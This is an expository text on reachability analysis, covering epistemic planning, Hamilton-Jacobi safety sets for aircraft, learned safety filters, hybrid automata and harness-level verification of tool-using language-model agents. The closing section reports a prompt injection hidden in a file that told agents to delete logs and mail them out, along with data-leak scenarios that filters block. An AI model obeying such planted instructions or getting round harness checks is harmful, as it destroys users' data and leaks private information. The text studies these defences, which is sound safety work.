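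Now the robot secretly checks the door, and the guard cannot tell whether it did. The action consists of two events: "the robot sees that the door is locked", which requires a locked door, and "nothing happens", which is always possible. The new worlds are all the pairs of an old world and an event that is possible there:

- locked, and the robot saw it
- locked, and nothing happened
- unlocked, and nothing happened

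An agent considers a new world possible if it considered the old world possible and cannot rule out the event. The robot now knows that the door is locked, while the guard still considers all three worlds possible.

The action increases the number of possible worlds from two to three without changing the door. Further actions can add more worlds, because the agents can be uncertain about each other's uncertainty to any depth. Even with one fact and two agents, there can be infinitely many different states, so the layered search may never end.

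Thomas Bolander and Mikkel Birkegaard Andersen proved in 2011 that plan existence is undecidable in epistemic planning. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017), this holds even with two agents and actions that change only what the agents know. The proofs use chains of worlds as unlimited memory, much as the proof for the access matrix used chains of subjects.

Later work examined how simple the preconditions can be, as measured by their modal depth, the largest number of nested "knows" operators in them. In *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, Achilleos (2026) settled the last open case by proving the problem undecidable for preconditions of depth 1 and actions that change no facts. The proof encodes Post's correspondence problem, the paired-word puzzle discussed under numeric planning, and treats each pair as a block with one word above the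 other. For example, if block 1 has 0 above 01 and block 2 has 10 above 0, placing block 1 before block 2 gives 010 in both rows.

In the encoding, two chains of worlds start from a common root, one for each row. A plan first adds blocks, then switches to a second stage, and then removes matching symbols from the ends of the chains:

| Action | Top chain | Bottom chain |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | empty | empty |
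| add block 1 | 0 | 01 |
| add block 2 | 010 | 010 |
| switch stage | 010 | 010 |
| remove 0 | 01 | 01 |
| remove 1 | 0 | 0 |
| remove 0 | empty | empty |

The goal is for both chains to be empty after the plan has added at least one block. If the last symbols differ, or one chain empties before the other, the removal leaves a mark that no later action can delete. A plan therefore exists if and only if the blocks have a solution.

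The actions change no facts, so they cannot write symbols. Each chain therefore ends in a small loop of spare worlds already labelled 0 and 1, and adding a block copies the worlds it needs from this loop. A world disappears when no event is possible there, so an action can remove a symbol by ruling out every event in its world. A precondition of depth 1 can inspect only a world and its direct neighbours, but this is enough to recognize the end of a chain.

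Achilleos's result holds for two or more agents under all the usual assumptions about knowledge. It also holds for a single agent, unless the agent always knows what it doesn't know. If a single agent always knows what it doesn't know and its knowledge is always true, nested knowledge adds nothing, so a state is just a set of possible worlds. Actions that change no facts can only remove worlds from this set, so a plan never needs more actions than there are worlds at the start. With only such actions, the problem is NP-complete.

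Other restrictions also make the problem decidable:

| Restriction | Deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|
| preconditions mention only facts | decidable |
| the same, and actions change no facts | PSPACE-complete |
| the same, and only certain actions, such as public and private announcements | NP-complete |
| no two events of an action are possible in the same world | decidable |

For the first row, *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* gives an upper bound of n + 1 nested exponentials on the running time when the goal has modal depth n. *Dynamic Term-Modal Logics for First-Order Epistemic Planning* (2019) reports that this class remains decidable in a first-order version of the problem. In the last row, each world has at most one successor per action, so the number of worlds never grows. The secret check above violates this condition because both of its events are possible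 in a world where the door is locked. Achilleos's proof must also violate it, because it lengthens the chains by copying worlds out of the loop.

*Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (2024) limits how deeply the planning agent reasons about what others know, without changing the actions. With finitely many facts and agents, statements up to a fixed depth can distinguish only finitely many states. A planner that stops at depth 2 may miss a plan that depends on what the guard thinks the robot thinks the guard knows. The omission is more serious in a safety check, because an intruder may reason one level deeper than the model represents.

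## Two aircraft on converging courses

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards an obstacle. It can't steer, and its brakes slow it by 5 m/s every second. It needs 20²/(2 · 5) = 40 metres to stop, so a collision is unavoidable once the obstacle is closer than 40 metres, even though the impact may still be almost four seconds away.

A hazard's backward reachable set contains the states from which a system can no longer avoid the hazard. For this car, the set contains every combination of distance d and speed v with d < v²/10. The critical distance is 10 metres at 10 m/s and 90 metres at 30 m/s. A driver outside the set can still avoid a crash, but may crash if they don't brake.

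In a finite world, an algorithm can work backwards from the hazard, adding states in rounds. Continuous motion has no next or previous state, so a differential equation has to replace the rounds.

### A game between two pilots

*A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) applies reachability analysis to two aircraft at the same altitude. The first tries to stay at least five nautical miles from the second. The analysis treats the second pilot as an opponent, even though that pilot may not be hostile, so that it covers every turn the second aircraft could make.

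Each aircraft has a position and a heading, which makes six numbers in total, but only the relative motion matters. The model therefore puts the evading aircraft at the origin, facing along the first axis. The other aircraft is x₁ miles ahead and x₂ miles to the left, and its heading differs by the angle x₃. If the speeds v₁ and v₂ are fixed and the pilots control only their turn rates, a for the evader and b for the other aircraft, the state x = (x₁, x₂, x₃) changes at the rates

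```
dx₁/dt = −v₁ + v₂ cos x₃ + a·x₂
dx₂/dt = v₂ sin x₃ − a·x₁
dx₃/dt = b − a
```

The terms a·x₂ and a·x₁ appear because the axes turn with the evader.

### The Hamilton-Jacobi equation

Mitchell and colleagues find the backward reachable set by calculating how close the aircraft get. Let g(x) be the current distance between the aircraft minus five miles, so that g(x) ≤ 0 describes the hazard. Let V(τ, x) be the smallest value of g during the next τ seconds if both pilots play as well as possible. The other aircraft can force a loss of separation within τ seconds if and only if V(τ, x) ≤ 0.

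The function V satisfies a Hamilton-Jacobi equation:

```
∂V/∂τ = min{0, H(x, ∇V)},   with V(0, x) = g(x)

H(x, p) = max over a of (min over b of p · f(x, a, b))
```

The symbols have the following meanings:

- f(x, a, b) lists the rates of change of the state, which for the aircraft are the three rates above.
- ∂V/∂τ is the rate at which V changes as the pilots get more time.
- ∇V is the gradient of V, which lists how strongly V depends on each coordinate of the state. It takes the place of p in H.
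- p · f multiplies each entry of p by the corresponding rate and adds the results, which gives the rate at which V changes along the motion.
- H, the Hamiltonian, is this rate when the evader picks a to make it as large as possible and the other pilot picks b to make it as small as possible.

The minimum with 0 keeps V from increasing with τ, because flying apart afterwards does not undo a loss of separation. Without it, the equation would describe the states from which the other aircraft can force a loss of separation at exactly the end of the period. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses "backward reachable set" only for those states, and "backward reachable tube" for the states that lead to the hazard at any time within the period.

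The braking car gives a simple check of the equation. Its state is (d, v), its rates of change are −v and −a, and the driver chooses a braking force a between 0 and 5. With full braking, the remaining distance after τ seconds is

V = d − vτ + 2.5τ²

until the car stops at τ = v/5. The left side of the equation is therefore −v + 5τ. The gradient is (1, −τ), so H is the maximum of −v + aτ, which is also −v + 5τ. After the car stops, V stays at d − v²/10. For a car at 20 m/s and 35 metres from the obstacle, V is 5 after two seconds and −5 after four. The car is still clear of the obstacle after two seconds, but it was already doomed at the start.

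For the aircraft, a and b appear in separate terms of p · f, so each pilot always does best by turning as fast as possible in one direction or the other, and it makes no difference who chooses first. In systems where the order does matter, Mitchell and colleagues let the opponent react to the evader's current choice, but not to future ones. This can only enlarge the set, so any error is on the safe side.

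In general, V has kinks where its gradient does not exist. The theory of viscosity solutions, a kind of generalized solution, still identifies the right function, and Mitchell and colleagues prove that this function describes the backward reachable set exactly.

They also tested the method on air traffic data from the control centre for northern California and Nevada. For each pair of aircraft, they checked whether either was in the other's backward reachable set, which extends many miles ahead of an aircraft but not far behind it. In about 1,600 cases, the method caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. One of the conflicts was between a flight from Philadelphia to San Francisco and one from Anchorage to Los Angeles, and the controller resolved it by telling the first aircraft to descend.

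### From avoiding to reaching

Now suppose g(x) ≤ 0 describes a goal, such as being close enough to a tanker to refuel, and the opponent is the wind. The agent wants to make V small and the wind makes it large, so the maximum and the minimum swap places:

H(x, p) = min over a of (max over b of p · f(x, a, b)).

The set V ≤ 0 now contains the states from which the agent can guarantee reaching the goal. Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb is to minimize over the inputs of the side that needs only one successful choice and maximize over the inputs of the side for which every choice must be covered.

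In the game between the two aircraft, as in a finite world, the evader cannot avoid a loss of separation if and only if the pursuer can force one, so one computation answers both questions.

Most flights have both a goal and a hazard. In a reach-avoid problem, the agent has to reach a target set and stay out of an unsafe set until it gets there. *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) defines the solution as the set of states from which some control achieves this within the time limit, whatever the disturbance. The two requirements have to be solved together. If a storm covers the runway, an aircraft may be able to reach the runway or stay out of the storm, but it can't do both.

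In *Hamilton-Jacobi formulation for reach-avoid differential games*, Margellos and Lygeros (2009) studied two aircraft that must avoid each other in wind while passing through "target windows", which are limits on where and when each plane must be to stay on schedule.

A solver can handle such problems with a small change to each time step. Let ℓ be at most 0 in the target and h be positive in the unsafe set. After each step, the solver replaces V by

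min{ℓ, max{V, h}}.

The maximum rules out unsafe states, and the minimum marks the target as reached. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) uses this form. A state in both the unsafe set and the target counts as a success, so the engineer should first remove any unsafe states from the target.

### What a grid can guarantee

Equations like these rarely have closed-form solutions, so the usual method stores V on a grid and updates it in small time steps. For two identical aircraft, mathematicians had already worked out the boundary of the set by hand, so Mitchell and colleagues could compare their grid solution with about 240,000 exact points. The largest error was about one grid cell, and the average was under 3% of a cell.

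These errors can make the computed set too large or too small. The method is designed for accuracy rather than over-approximation, so the computed set may leave out some states from which a collision is unavoidable. A finer grid reduces the error, but the engineer still doesn't know how much remains. If the engineer knows a bound e on the error in V, they can cover the whole true set by treating every state with a computed value of at most e as unsafe. When the target is a goal to reach, the engineer should rely only on states with a computed value of at most −e.

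The time and memory required grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. A grid with 81 points per dimension has about 531,000 points in three dimensions and 2.8 × 10¹¹ in six. At four bytes per point, the six-dimensional grid would take over a terabyte to store. In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues found four or five dimensions slow but feasible.

Computers have since become much faster without changing this growth. Weekly and Bayen solve the problem of the two aircraft in 9 milliseconds on one graphics processor, and a four-dimensional pursuit problem on 31⁴ points in 16 milliseconds. A robot can therefore recompute the set whenever the wind or the obstacles change, instead of relying on one computed before the mission. Their solver handles only two to four dimensions. They describe its results as certified, but it approximates V on a grid. Close agreement with another grid solver is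 good evidence that the program is correct, but it does not prove that the set contains every unsafe state.

Engineers can sometimes reduce the number of dimensions and still keep the analysis conservative. Bansal and colleagues describe methods that drop a coordinate from the state and let the opponent choose its value. This gives the opponent more power, so the hazard's backward reachable set can only grow, which leads to more false alarms.

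### Learned value functions

A neural network can represent V without a grid. DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced in 2021, trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at randomly chosen states and times. If the equation held exactly everywhere, the network would give the true V. In practice some error always remains, and two recent methods try to control it.

Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, prove a bound that holds at every point. They give a solver called dReal the formula "at this state and time, the network violates the equation by more than ε₂". If the solver proves that no such point exists, the network's value differs from the true one by at most

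ε₁ + ε₂ · (time remaining),

where ε₁ bounds the error at time zero. If the solver finds a point, the network trains on states near it and tries again.

Solanki and colleagues' test system is a point that a force speeds up or slows down, essentially the braking car without the obstacle. The network had 16 neurons in one hidden layer. The solver certified a total error of 0.3 after 23 minutes, then found a counterexample to 0.27 in 22 seconds. After more training, it certified 0.27 and later 0.243, which took another 92 minutes, but failed to certify the next target, 0.219. The bound is rather loose, since an error of 0.243 would enlarge the radius of the starting set x₁² + x₂² ≤ 0.5 from 0.71 to 0.86. They note that the solver also limits the size of the network.

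Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, handle many more dimensions but give a weaker guarantee. DeepReach penalizes errors in both directions equally, so it can easily classify unsafe states as safe. ConDR trains for two inequalities instead:

```
V ≤ g    and    ∂V/∂τ − H(x, ∇V) ≤ −ε
```

A function that starts at g and satisfies these inequalities everywhere is never above the true V, so its unsafe set contains the true unsafe set. The network's design guarantees the first inequality, and training pushes the network towards satisfying the second. The margin ε allows for small errors in training or in the aircraft model.

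A network could satisfy both inequalities by labeling every state unsafe, and one trained with a simplified objective did so in a test. The full method therefore also rewards the network for staying close to the limit.

Givens and colleagues used the trained networks as safety filters. A simple controller flies the vehicle until V reaches zero, and then the filter takes over with the best evasive action. These are the shares of runs that ended in a collision:

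| System | Dimensions | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two aircraft, simple pursuer | 3 | 17.8% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| two aircraft, learned pursuer | 3 | 21.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| two aircraft, simple pursuer | 6 | 14.0% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| two aircraft, learned pursuer | 6 | 16.0% | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| three cooperating vehicles | 9 | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| quadrotor and an obstacle | 13 | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

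The six-dimensional version is the same aircraft problem in absolute coordinates. All the runs with two aircraft began in states that a grid solution had classified as safe, so a perfect filter would have prevented every collision. The last two systems have too many dimensions to check this way, so some of their runs may have started in states where failure was unavoidable.

The proof that ConDR is conservative applies only to an exact solution of its modified equation. The trained networks violated the inequalities at 1 to 3% of sampled points. Givens and colleagues use 200,000 samples to derive a bound on the violation. With 99.9% confidence, the bound holds for 99% of the states and times they sample from. A pursuer that looks for weaknesses could steer the aircraft into the remaining 1%.

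### Filters that work from camera images

Some hazards are hard to express in coordinates. A robot that lifts an open bag of sweets by the wrong end will spill them, but nobody has a practical equation for that. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaces the equations with a world model. This is a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change that state. A classifier trained on labelled images recognizes failures. Reinforcement learning then approximates a value function that shows when a failure has become unavoidable.

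In a simulation of a car and an obstacle, where the exact answer was known, the filter kept the car safe for 240 of 250 starting states from which it could stay safe. A filter that used the car's true position did so for 246. In a simulation where a robot had to lift a block from between two others, a block fell over in 20% of runs with the filter, down from 36% without it. On a real robot arm, the filter stopped a human operator from jerking the bag upwards but allowed safe ways of lifting it.

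Nakamura and colleagues write that even an exact solution would give an assurance only with respect to the training data. When they trained a model on a car that never turned right, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. The missing data caused false alarms in this case, but it can also hide hazards. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that a world model can hallucinate in situations that its training data covers poorly. The value function also averages over the model's random predictions instead of assuming the worst one.

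Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, add a statistical guarantee. They set the filter's threshold using actions that are known to be hazardous, so that it accepts a new hazardous action with a probability of at most 2%. This holds if the new hazards come from the same distribution as the old ones. In their test, a ball rolls through a maze with a block in a random place. They compared three encoders, the networks that turn images into latent states:

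| Encoder | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| world model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| world model, also trained on safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| separate encoder, trained only on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

The first filter met the 2% target overall but accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused. The block was visible in the images, but the encoder had dropped it from the latent state. Mootz and colleagues confirmed this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The first filter distinguished the scenes in none of the pairs, and the third in 86%. A filter can therefore have a low average rate of missed hazards and still be unable to detect a whole type of hazard. The thresholds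 also came from random actions, and Mootz and colleagues leave the actions that a planner would propose to future work.

### Modes and jumps

Real aircraft also switch between modes, such as cruising and turning away. A hybrid automaton combines such discrete modes with continuous motion. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) describes its three main parts. Flow conditions determine how the continuous variables change in each mode, invariant conditions must hold for the system to stay in that mode, and jump conditions set the variables' values when it enters the next one.

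For example, an aircraft might keep its heading in "cruise" and turn by one degree per second in "evade". If the invariant of "cruise" requires the other aircraft to be at least ten miles away, the automaton has to leave that mode when the distance falls to ten miles. The jump to "evade" could set a timer to zero. A timed automaton is the special case in which all the continuous variables are clocks.

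Dennis and colleagues report that hybrid automata scale poorly when the decisions become complicated. They instead verify the decision-making program on its own, checking that it never chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. The accuracy of those beliefs depends on the sensors and the physics, which have to be analysed separately.

Thomas Henzinger, Peter Kopke, Anuj Puri and Pravin Varaiya showed in 1995 how little can be added to clocks before reachability becomes undecidable. In a rectangular automaton, each variable changes at a rate between two constants, which can differ from mode to mode, and conditions compare variables only with constants. The fuel level in a tank that drains by two to three litres per minute is such a variable. A rectangular automaton is initialized if it resets a variable whenever the limits on that variable's rate change. Reachability is decidable for initialized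 rectangular automata because an algorithm can translate them into timed automata. The algorithm replaces the fuel level with two variables, its lowest and highest possible values. Each changes at a fixed rate, so the algorithm can rescale it into a clock.

Adding a single stopwatch to a timed automaton makes reachability undecidable. A stopwatch is a clock that can pause and later continue from the same value. An engineer might use one to limit the total time an engine spends at full thrust. The stopwatch's rate changes between 1 and 0 without a reset, so the automaton is not initialized. The stopwatch can add up the lengths of separate intervals, and comparing sums of times with a constant also made reachability undecidable for the coffee robot.

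Many ordinary planning problems lie beyond this boundary. If a robot's battery drains faster when driving than when waiting, its charge changes rate without being reset. The braking car isn't rectangular, because the rate at which the distance shrinks depends on the speed. The motion of the aircraft isn't rectangular either, because it involves sines and cosines.

In hybrid planning, the planner chooses actions while continuous processes run in the background. Sarwar (2025) points out in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* that because hybrid planning is undecidable, a planner's failure to find a plan leaves the user unsure whether none exists or the planner has reached the limits of what an algorithm can decide.

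### Tolerating a small error

Limiting the duration and the number of mode changes does not always help. If the conditions contain functions such as sines, an algorithm may be unable to tell whether a quantity is exactly zero or just extremely small. Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke proposed a way around this in 2012. The user picks a tolerance δ > 0, and the algorithm gives one of two answers:

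- **Unreachable:** no history within the limits satisfies the conditions.
- **δ-reachable:** some history satisfies the conditions after each is loosened by δ, so that d ≤ 0 becomes d ≤ δ, for example.

If both answers are correct, the algorithm may return either. This relaxed question is decidable for a very wide class of functions, provided all variables, the duration and the number of mode changes are bounded.

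Suppose a car at 20 m/s brakes fully as soon as it detects an obstacle and stops in 40 metres. Distances are in metres, times are in seconds, and δ is 0.01. If the obstacle is 41 metres away, the car stops a metre short of it. Loosening the conditions by δ does not close this gap, so the algorithm must return "unreachable". If the obstacle is 40.005 metres away, the car stops five millimetres short, and the algorithm may report a collision even though the exact conditions rule it out.

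For a hazard, "unreachable" is a proof of safety within the limits, while "δ-reachable" may be a false alarm. Even then, an engineer should probably worry about a design that avoids a collision by five millimetres. The solver dReal works this way, so Solanki and colleagues can trust it when it finds no point with a larger error.

An "unreachable" answer for a goal proves that no plan exists within the limits. Sarwar uses such checks, with δ = 0.01, to determine whether a planner failed because no plan existed. A "δ-reachable" answer is less useful to a planner, because the plan may narrowly miss the goal or need slightly more fuel than the tank holds. The planner can replay the plan under stricter conditions, or use a goal that leaves some margin.

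## Tool-using agents built on language models

A language model produces text, so it cannot delete a file or send an email by itself. In an agent, surrounding software called the harness gives the model a list of tools, carries out or refuses the tool calls that the model proposes, and returns the results. The reachability question is then whether some sequence of tool calls leads to a given situation, such as a finished report or a deleted database.

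Researchers model checked software agents long before language models chose the actions. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, checked programs with explicit beliefs, goals and rules. Under one sample rule, an agent goes shopping if its goal is to eat and it believes it has money but no food. Their model checker followed every possible execution of such a program, with no restrictions on the environment. As in the later work of Dennis and colleagues, it checked only the agent's choices given its beliefs, because no model of the real world is exact enough to determine the outcomes.

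A language model has no list of rules for a checker to follow. More recent work therefore models the tools and the harness, and assumes that the agent may propose any available call at any time.

### A calculator that arrives during the task

An ordinary action theory lists all actions and their effects in advance, but a harness can load and remove tools while the agent is working. Ji (2026), in *Reconfigurable Action Theories*, describes such changes with an action theory that has a core, which is always active, and optional modules, each of which adds fluents, actions and laws. Loading or unloading a module is itself an action. A configuration ⟨K, s⟩ consists of the set K of active modules and a state s that gives a value to every fluent in the core and these modules.

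In Ji's running example, an agent has to compute 23 × 17 but has no calculator. The core contains one fluent, taskDone, and the action finishTask, which makes it true. The calculator is a module named cal with these laws, in slightly simplified notation:

```
register(cal)      causes  registered(cal)
multiply(23,17)    causes  answer(391)
clearAnswer(391)   causes  ¬answer(391)

ready(cal)    if  registered(cal) ∧ ¬taskDone
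¬ready(cal)   if  ¬registered(cal) ∨ taskDone

multiply(23,17) is impossible if ¬ready(cal)

on loading:  ¬registered(cal), ¬answer(391)
```

The first three lines give the effects of actions, and the two lines about "ready" hold in every state. The last line is the initializer, which sets the module's own fluents when the harness loads it.

Loading a module changes the theory, so Ji must specify which theory governs the loading step. The old theory determines whether the action is possible and what it changes directly. The new theory supplies the laws that must hold in the resulting state, such as the two about readiness. These laws can also prevent loading. Suppose a policy module's only law rules out states with a finished task. Once the task is finished, the harness cannot load this module, because the resulting state would violate the law and nothing makes the task unfinished again.

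The calculator's run looks like this:

| Action | Calculator | Registered | Answer | Can multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | absent | – | – | – |
| load(cal) | loaded | no | none | no |
| register(cal) | loaded | yes | none | yes |
| multiply(23,17) | loaded | yes | 391 | yes |
| unload(cal) | absent | – | – | – |

Unloading the calculator leads back to the initial configuration because taskDone is still false. Reloading it does not restore the answer, since the initializer resets the module.

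A layered search finds eight reachable configurations, all within four actions of the start. If the goal is a finished task with a stored answer, the plan is [load(cal); register(cal); multiply(23,17); finishTask]. An agent that finishes the task before multiplying can never reach this goal, because the calculator is then no longer ready and no action reopens the task. The search also proves that an unregistered calculator never holds an answer, although the laws allow such a state.

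### Why changing tools does not make the problem harder

With m optional modules and f fluents, there are at most 2^m · 3^f configurations, because each module is active or inactive and each fluent is true, false or absent. For the calculator, with one optional module and four fluents, the limit is 2 · 3⁴ = 162.

Each configuration has a short description, and an algorithm can check in polynomial time whether an action leads from one given configuration to another, so the halving method from the finite world still works with polynomial memory. Reachability is also PSPACE-hard, because a core without any modules can already express every propositional STRIPS problem. It is therefore PSPACE-complete, as it is when the tools never change.

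A fixed theory could represent the calculator with a flag that indicates whether it is loaded, and Ji shows how to translate executions of limited length into such a theory. Keeping the modules separate, however, makes it easier to see what a new tool affects. For instance, Ji proves conditions under which a new module leaves the effects of existing actions on existing facts unchanged. Roughly, the module may read existing fluents but change only its own, and must not block any existing action. The calculator meets these conditions.

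The result requires a finite catalogue of modules, fixed in advance, so it does not cover an agent that keeps writing new tools. An unlimited supply of new objects made safety undecidable for the access matrix.

Even with a fixed catalogue, the search can be slow. Ji used a general-purpose logic solver with a limit of 20 minutes. In one test, the agent had to load each of n tools, use them in a fixed order and unload them. The solver found a plan for 64 tools in 195 seconds but ran out of time with 128. In another test, the agent had to assign each job its own workspace. The solver took about two seconds with 20 jobs and 20 workspaces. With one workspace too few, a person can rule out a plan by counting, as with the matches and fuses, but the solver needed 135 seconds to do so for ten jobs and ran out of time with twelve.

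### Predicting what three harnesses allow

Ji compared models of this kind with recorded runs of three existing harnesses. For each attempted tool call, change of tools or external write to a file, the model had to predict whether the harness would carry it out and what the next configuration would be.

| Harness | Attempts | Carried out | Refused | Predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Harness | 39 | 31 | 8 | 39 |
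| Pi | 24 | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| OpenHands | 13 | 12 | 1 | 13 |

The DeepSeek tests involved a plugin that blocks the agent from changing a file unless the agent has seen the current version. Its module has two fluents, for whether the agent has seen the file and whether that observation is still current. Both are false after the plugin loads. Reading the file makes both true, and an outside write makes the second false. In the recorded run, the harness refused the agent's write after an outside change and accepted it after the agent read the file again. When the test program unloaded the plugin and changed the file again, the agent's next write succeeded without a read and overwrote the outside change.

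Suppose the hazard is that the agent overwrites a change it has not read. In Ji's model, this is unreachable while the plugin stays loaded, but reachable if unloading the plugin is an available action. An engineer who relies on the plugin must also control who can unload it.

One of the Pi tests shows how a model of an agent can miss a hazard. The language model could not call a search tool directly, but it could call a query tool that used the search tool internally. An analysis that included only the tools on the language model's list would have missed these internal searches. Ji's model has separate actions for direct and internal searches. The OpenHands test shows that removing a tool does not undo its earlier effects. The server removed an arithmetic tool after the agent had saved the tool's result in a report. Later calls to the tool failed, but the report remained.

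All 76 predictions were correct, but the models cover only a few calls and values. The DeepSeek model, for example, includes just seven possible file contents. It also allows only one action at a time, so it cannot represent an outside write that happens between the plugin's check and the agent's write. Representing such a write would require separate actions for the start and end of a call.

### A risk bound for any language model

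Ji's models record which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) estimates the probabilities from logs and derives a limit on the risk. Its method places a filter between the language model and its tools. The filter summarizes the situation in a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has write permission and whether a user has confirmed the change. For each combination of facts, it permits some types of tool call and blocks the others, but it always permits the agent to stop.

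This gives a Markov decision process with unknown probabilities. For each state and call, the engineer lists the possible next states, and the logs show how often each occurred. Let n be the number of observations, k the number of possible next states, R the number of state-call pairs and δ the accepted chance of error. The sum of the differences between the observed frequencies and the true probabilities is then at most

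β = √( (2/n) · ln((2ᵏ − 2) · R / δ) )

for all pairs at once, with confidence 1 − δ. Suppose there are 100 pairs, and one of them has two possible outcomes that each occurred in half of 4,000 observations. With δ = 0.05, β is about 0.064, so the true probability of each outcome lies between about 0.468 and 0.532.

The engineer must fix n before looking at the logs and use only the first n observations of each pair. Otherwise the estimate could be biased, because earlier outcomes affect how often an agent tries a call. If the logs contain fewer than n observations of a pair, the method treats every distribution over the listed outcomes as possible.

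The certificate takes the worst case twice, over the permitted calls and over the probabilities that the logs cannot rule out. Let C(s, a) be the set of these probability distributions for call a in state s. The highest risk within k calls is

V̄ₖ(s) = max over permitted a of (max over q in C(s, a) of Σ q(s′) · V̄ₖ₋₁(s′)),

where V̄ is 1 in unsafe states and 0 after a safe stop. With confidence 1 − δ, no language model behind the filter has a higher probability than V̄_T of causing harm within T calls. An operator can replace the language model without recomputing anything. Baheri and Wei call this a reach-avoid problem, but the certificate covers only the hazard and does not promise that the agent finishes its task.

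The guarantee depends on five assumptions:

- The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current facts and the call, not on the rest of the history.
- Unsafe states are permanent.
- Stopping is always possible and safe.
- The tools respond in the same way whichever language model makes the call.
- The engineer's lists of possible next states are complete.

The last assumption lets the method block hazards that never appear in the logs. In a simulated file system, Baheri and Wei built filters from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never came close to harm. One filter treated the observed frequencies as exact, so it certified zero risk and blocked nothing. With that filter in place, an adversarial controller caused harm in every trial. The robust filter blocked about four of the 96 state-call pairs, and the same kind of controller never caused harm. But if the engineer's lists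 had omitted the harmful outcomes, the robust filter would have missed them too.

On a small grid with known probabilities, the certified risk was 7.2%, while the true worst case was 0.9%. In 200 further datasets, the true risk never exceeded the certified one. This caution restricts the agent, since the filter on the grid blocked half of the available moves.

Baheri and Wei then put the same filter in front of seven controllers: the scripted agent, and three small language models each run with and without randomness. Without the filter, the worst controller caused harm in 84.7% of its runs. With it, none of the 1,050 runs caused harm, so their average rate of harm is at most 0.29% with 95% confidence. In some runs, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the logs and mail them out. When the largest model ran without randomness and without the filter, this attack succeeded in 31 of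 39 runs. The filter blocked the deletion in all 39, and the model completed its real task as often as before.

### What the halting problem rules out

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *SoK* that nobody can verify such agents in advance. An agent with external memory and repeated tool calls is Turing-complete, meaning it can imitate any computer program, so predicting whether it will ever take a certain action is as hard as the halting problem.

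The proof has the same form as the one about division by zero. It uses an agent whose instructions are to simulate an arbitrary Turing machine M and delete the root directory if and only if M halts.

The theorem shows that no single algorithm can tell, for every agent with unlimited memory, whether it will violate its permissions. The question may still be answerable for a particular agent, and Shi and colleagues mention that an agent that does nothing is always safe. The theorem also concerns the actions that the agent will attempt. If the harness has no tool for deleting the root directory, or refuses every call to delete it, the directory is safe whether or not M halts.

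A verifier can therefore check which situations the harness allows without predicting the language model, by treating the model as free to choose any available action. If the harness has finitely many states, a search can determine whether a hazard is reachable. If it is unreachable, no language model, prompt or injected instruction can lead to it. If it is reachable, the search returns a sequence of calls that leads to it, and a simple program that makes these calls would be an unsafe controller. The search thus determines exactly whether every possible controller is safe behind the harness.

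However, a reachable hazard may be a false alarm for a particular language model. In an example from Shi and colleagues, an agent with permission to read email could summarize meeting notes or collect password reset links. If the agent can also send email, the check reports that it can leak the links, even if it never would. The engineer must then either restrict the tools, for instance by blocking outgoing mail after the agent has read private messages, or rely on other evidence about the model. Shi and colleagues are right that fixed permissions cannot separate good uses of a tool from bad ones, but this limitation does not depend on the halting problem.

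Another objection to filters that judge each action in its context is that a harmless-looking command may prepare for a harmful one. A filter based on reachability can account for this because it has already checked every sequence of actions the harness permits, so it doesn't have to predict which one the language model will produce.

The harness model must remain finite, which is difficult if a tool runs arbitrary code. Predicting exactly what that code will do is undecidable. The engineer can instead assume that each call to that tool may make any change the sandbox allows. This keeps the check conservative but causes more false alarms.

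*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a calendar agent that reschedules meetings and emails the participants. The hazard is an email that reveals a private medical appointment to colleagues. The paper's model contains the tools and the messages between them, with labels for private data. Without added rules, the analyser Alloy quickly finds a sequence of calls that leaks private data. With rules that require the user's confirmation or block the flow of that data, it finds no such sequence, and harmless sequences remain possible. As in bounded model checking, this proves the absence of leaks only for histories up to a fixed length.

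### Whether the model matches the system

Both the model and the statement of the hazard can be wrong. A safety proof can be invalid if the model omits a call that the real harness accepts, just as it can if the model omits the possibility that the laboratory door blows shut. If a medical appointment is labeled "public", the calendar agent can reveal it without breaking any rule. Ji notes that formal checks cannot establish that the chosen laws match the software.

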